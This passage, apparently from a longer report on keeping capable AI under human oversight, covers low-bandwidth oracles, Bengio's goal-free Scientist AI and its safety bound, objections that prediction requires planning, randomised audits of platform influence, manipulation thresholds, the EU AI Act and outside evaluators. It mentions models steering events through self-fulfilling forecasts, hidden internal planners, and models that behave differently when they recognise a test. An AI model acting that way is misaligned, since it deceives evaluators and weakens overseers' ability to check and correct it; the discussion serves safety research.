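Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much an oracle can convey. A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. Choosing from 32 options conveys at most 5 bits, which is enough to identify a share but too little to contain a speech. For a list of *n* shares, the oracle might receive a reward of (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *r* is the chosen share's performance rank. It would receive 1 for choosing the best performer and 0 for choosing the worst.

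An oracle can be limited to choosing from 32 answers that people have checked in advance. People always read its choice, so if investors buy whatever it names, it can make its own answer true. But it can handle some questions that a counterfactual oracle can't, such as which research project to fund. People could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The design might work on a system much more capable than its overseers, because they can check the answers without understanding how the system chooses between them. They still have to be right that all 32 are safe.

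Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, would instead make prediction public. People and AI systems would register forecasts in a shared network, along with their evidence and assumptions, and anyone could ask it about, say, Beijing's rush hour on 5 July 2050. Overseers would then have forecasts that didn't come from the system they were overseeing. But forecasters would earn money or reputation when their published forecasts came true, which would bring back the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts that a counterfactual oracle removes.

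### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to train a predictor that never acquires goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues argue that a machine needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting to be a dangerous agent. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by stating probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is. The system would carry no memory from one question to the next.

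*AI Safety* (2026) develops the predictor's training. Before training starts, software turns most text into a record of who said what. For example, if a company says its product is safe, the statement counts as evidence that the company said so, and the predictor still has to estimate whether the product is safe. This is meant to let the predictor learn from what people write without copying their aims.

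Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers fix the data before training begins, and they may not choose between versions of the predictor by comparing their effects in use.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a chance between 25 and 75 percent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance. An ordinary predictor could steer the number to +5 by announcing 75 percent whenever it was below +5 and 25 percent whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images. If it pulls the number right at +3, it must pull equally hard to the left at −3, and at 0 it can't pull at all. It therefore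 can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still hold the number near 0, so the protection is partial.

Some questions will still have several answers that would each come true once published, as in the bank example. Separate software would then choose among them by written rules that people can inspect, such as picking the answer predicted to do the least harm. For the bank, it would publish 0 percent. The system would still steer events, but the steering would happen in software that people can read, and whoever writes the rules would gain power.

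The same software would include a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the predictor as a guardrail on other AI systems. Their 2025 plan requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. *AI Safety* argues that the guardrail would also need independent checks.

### How strong the safety case is

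Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of a chosen harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The predictors that could exist before training can be sorted into narrow bands by their training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

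Those numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones directly, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to allow such a harm. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

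They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a predictor that underrated the danger of one common kind of conversation could make all 10,000 mistakes for that reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that broad flaws tend to raise the training error, which gives training a way to remove them. Still, the limit is useful only if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error. Researchers could test this by training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the test couldn't prove it.

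According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the safety case covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. It does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor. So even if the argument succeeds, a would-be ruler could still ask the predictor for forecasts and act on them.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In September 2026 LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and those products will initially check the actions of other companies' models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the project as an architectural bet that developers can put growing ability into explanation and prediction instead of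 open-ended action. Nobody yet knows whether such a predictor can keep up with the agents it is supposed to guard against.

### Whether good prediction needs steering

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can cleanly separate prediction from steering. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman prediction itself takes planning. To make better predictions, a physicist may have to design an experiment, start building the apparatus, discover that it needs stronger magnets and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next takes some strategy. A real machine also need not have separate parts for predicting and steering.

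Bengio proposes putting the planning where people can see it. LawZero describes a generator that suggests ideas, such as an explanation or an intermediate step in a proof, and a neutral estimator that estimates how likely each one is to be true. Separate software with a guardrail would handle any searches for information or use of tools.

Today's forecasting bots lend this some support. Cassi's system plans its research but has no evident stake in the events it forecasts. A machine can choose its next calculation without having a preference about who wins an election. The objection succeeds only if a system that is good at organising its thoughts would also come to make plans for the outside world, such as getting more computers or making people easier to predict.

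Consequence invariance removes the most obvious reason for a planner to form inside the network, because training never favours a predictor for having changed the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that one could still form, with beliefs that it never expresses in words. They argue that such a planner would either show up in the system's stated explanations or need coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare.

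The objection shows that developers can't get a pure predictor just by asking for good predictions, but they may still be able to build one. The objection also implies that a system that has to wait for people to approve and run its experiments will learn more slowly than a rival that runs its own.

### Comparing people inside and outside its reach

Overseers can measure a system's influence without knowing how it works, using the kind of randomised comparison described for the proposed law. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this for Facebook without needing the company to change anything. They paid randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those users knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised and they felt somewhat happier.

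Researchers can test a particular algorithm only if the company that runs it cooperates, and even then the company can unintentionally change the result by altering the baseline. In 2020 Meta let a team of academics give some consenting users a chronological feed for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that these users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but that their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its normal algorithm during the study, so the comparison group wasn't getting the usual feed.

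Such audits measure a system's total effect on what people think and do, including unintended effects, which is the part of its power that matters most to the public. They don't reveal what the system can predict or what it aims at. Performative power, the measure that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, would add an estimate of how much a platform could change its users' behavior if it tried.

An audit of this kind can work on a system far more capable than its overseers, because they don't need to follow the system's reasoning. They do need to control who is exposed to the system, measure the results independently, and have enough unexposed people for comparison. To measure a shift in opinion to within half a percentage point, which could decide a close election, they would need about 77,000 people in each group. The method can't be used on a system that influences everyone, for example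 through prices or laws, because there would be no unexposed group.

### Thresholds and legal duties

Some developers set a level of manipulative ability at which they promise extra safeguards. Google DeepMind added such a level to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025 and left the problem to its usage rules. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

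These tests measure how much a model can influence people in conversation, mainly so that developers can prevent misuse. They cover little of the influence a model could have through money or institutions. They would also become less reliable with more capable systems, since researchers have already found models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold helps only if the developer has safeguards that work on a model that capable.

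Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously weakens their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to, so it can apply to influence that a model learned by accident.

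The ban would probably not have protected the doctor whom a machine steered to a village, because everything she learned was true and moving there did her no obvious harm. The ban also applies only where people make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and as the example of the 4,500 supporters showed, that can be impossible to prove for any one person. The legal test still applies when the machine is more able than its overseers, but somebody has to notice the manipulation before the ban can be enforced.

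The act also requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, including hiring, lending and trying to influence how people vote. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, overrule it and stop it. This requirement was set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

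The duty covers decisions that a person can review one at a time. It would be much weaker against a superintelligence, because nobody can sensibly overrule an answer they can't judge. An overseer could stop the system without being able to judge its answers, but only if they still wanted to.

### Outside evaluators

Developers sometimes let outsiders test a model before its release. METR, a nonprofit, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in this way. Such tests can show what a model can do, but a more capable system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, whether by outsiders or by its developer.

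Evaluators who could also see a company's records would learn things that an audit of users can't reveal, such as how the company trained a model and what it found in its own tests. The evaluators' general impression of a system's character would be worth little if the system were more capable than they are, because it could influence them too. But with the records, they could check whether its developers had rewarded it for winning people's approval without having to trust the system.
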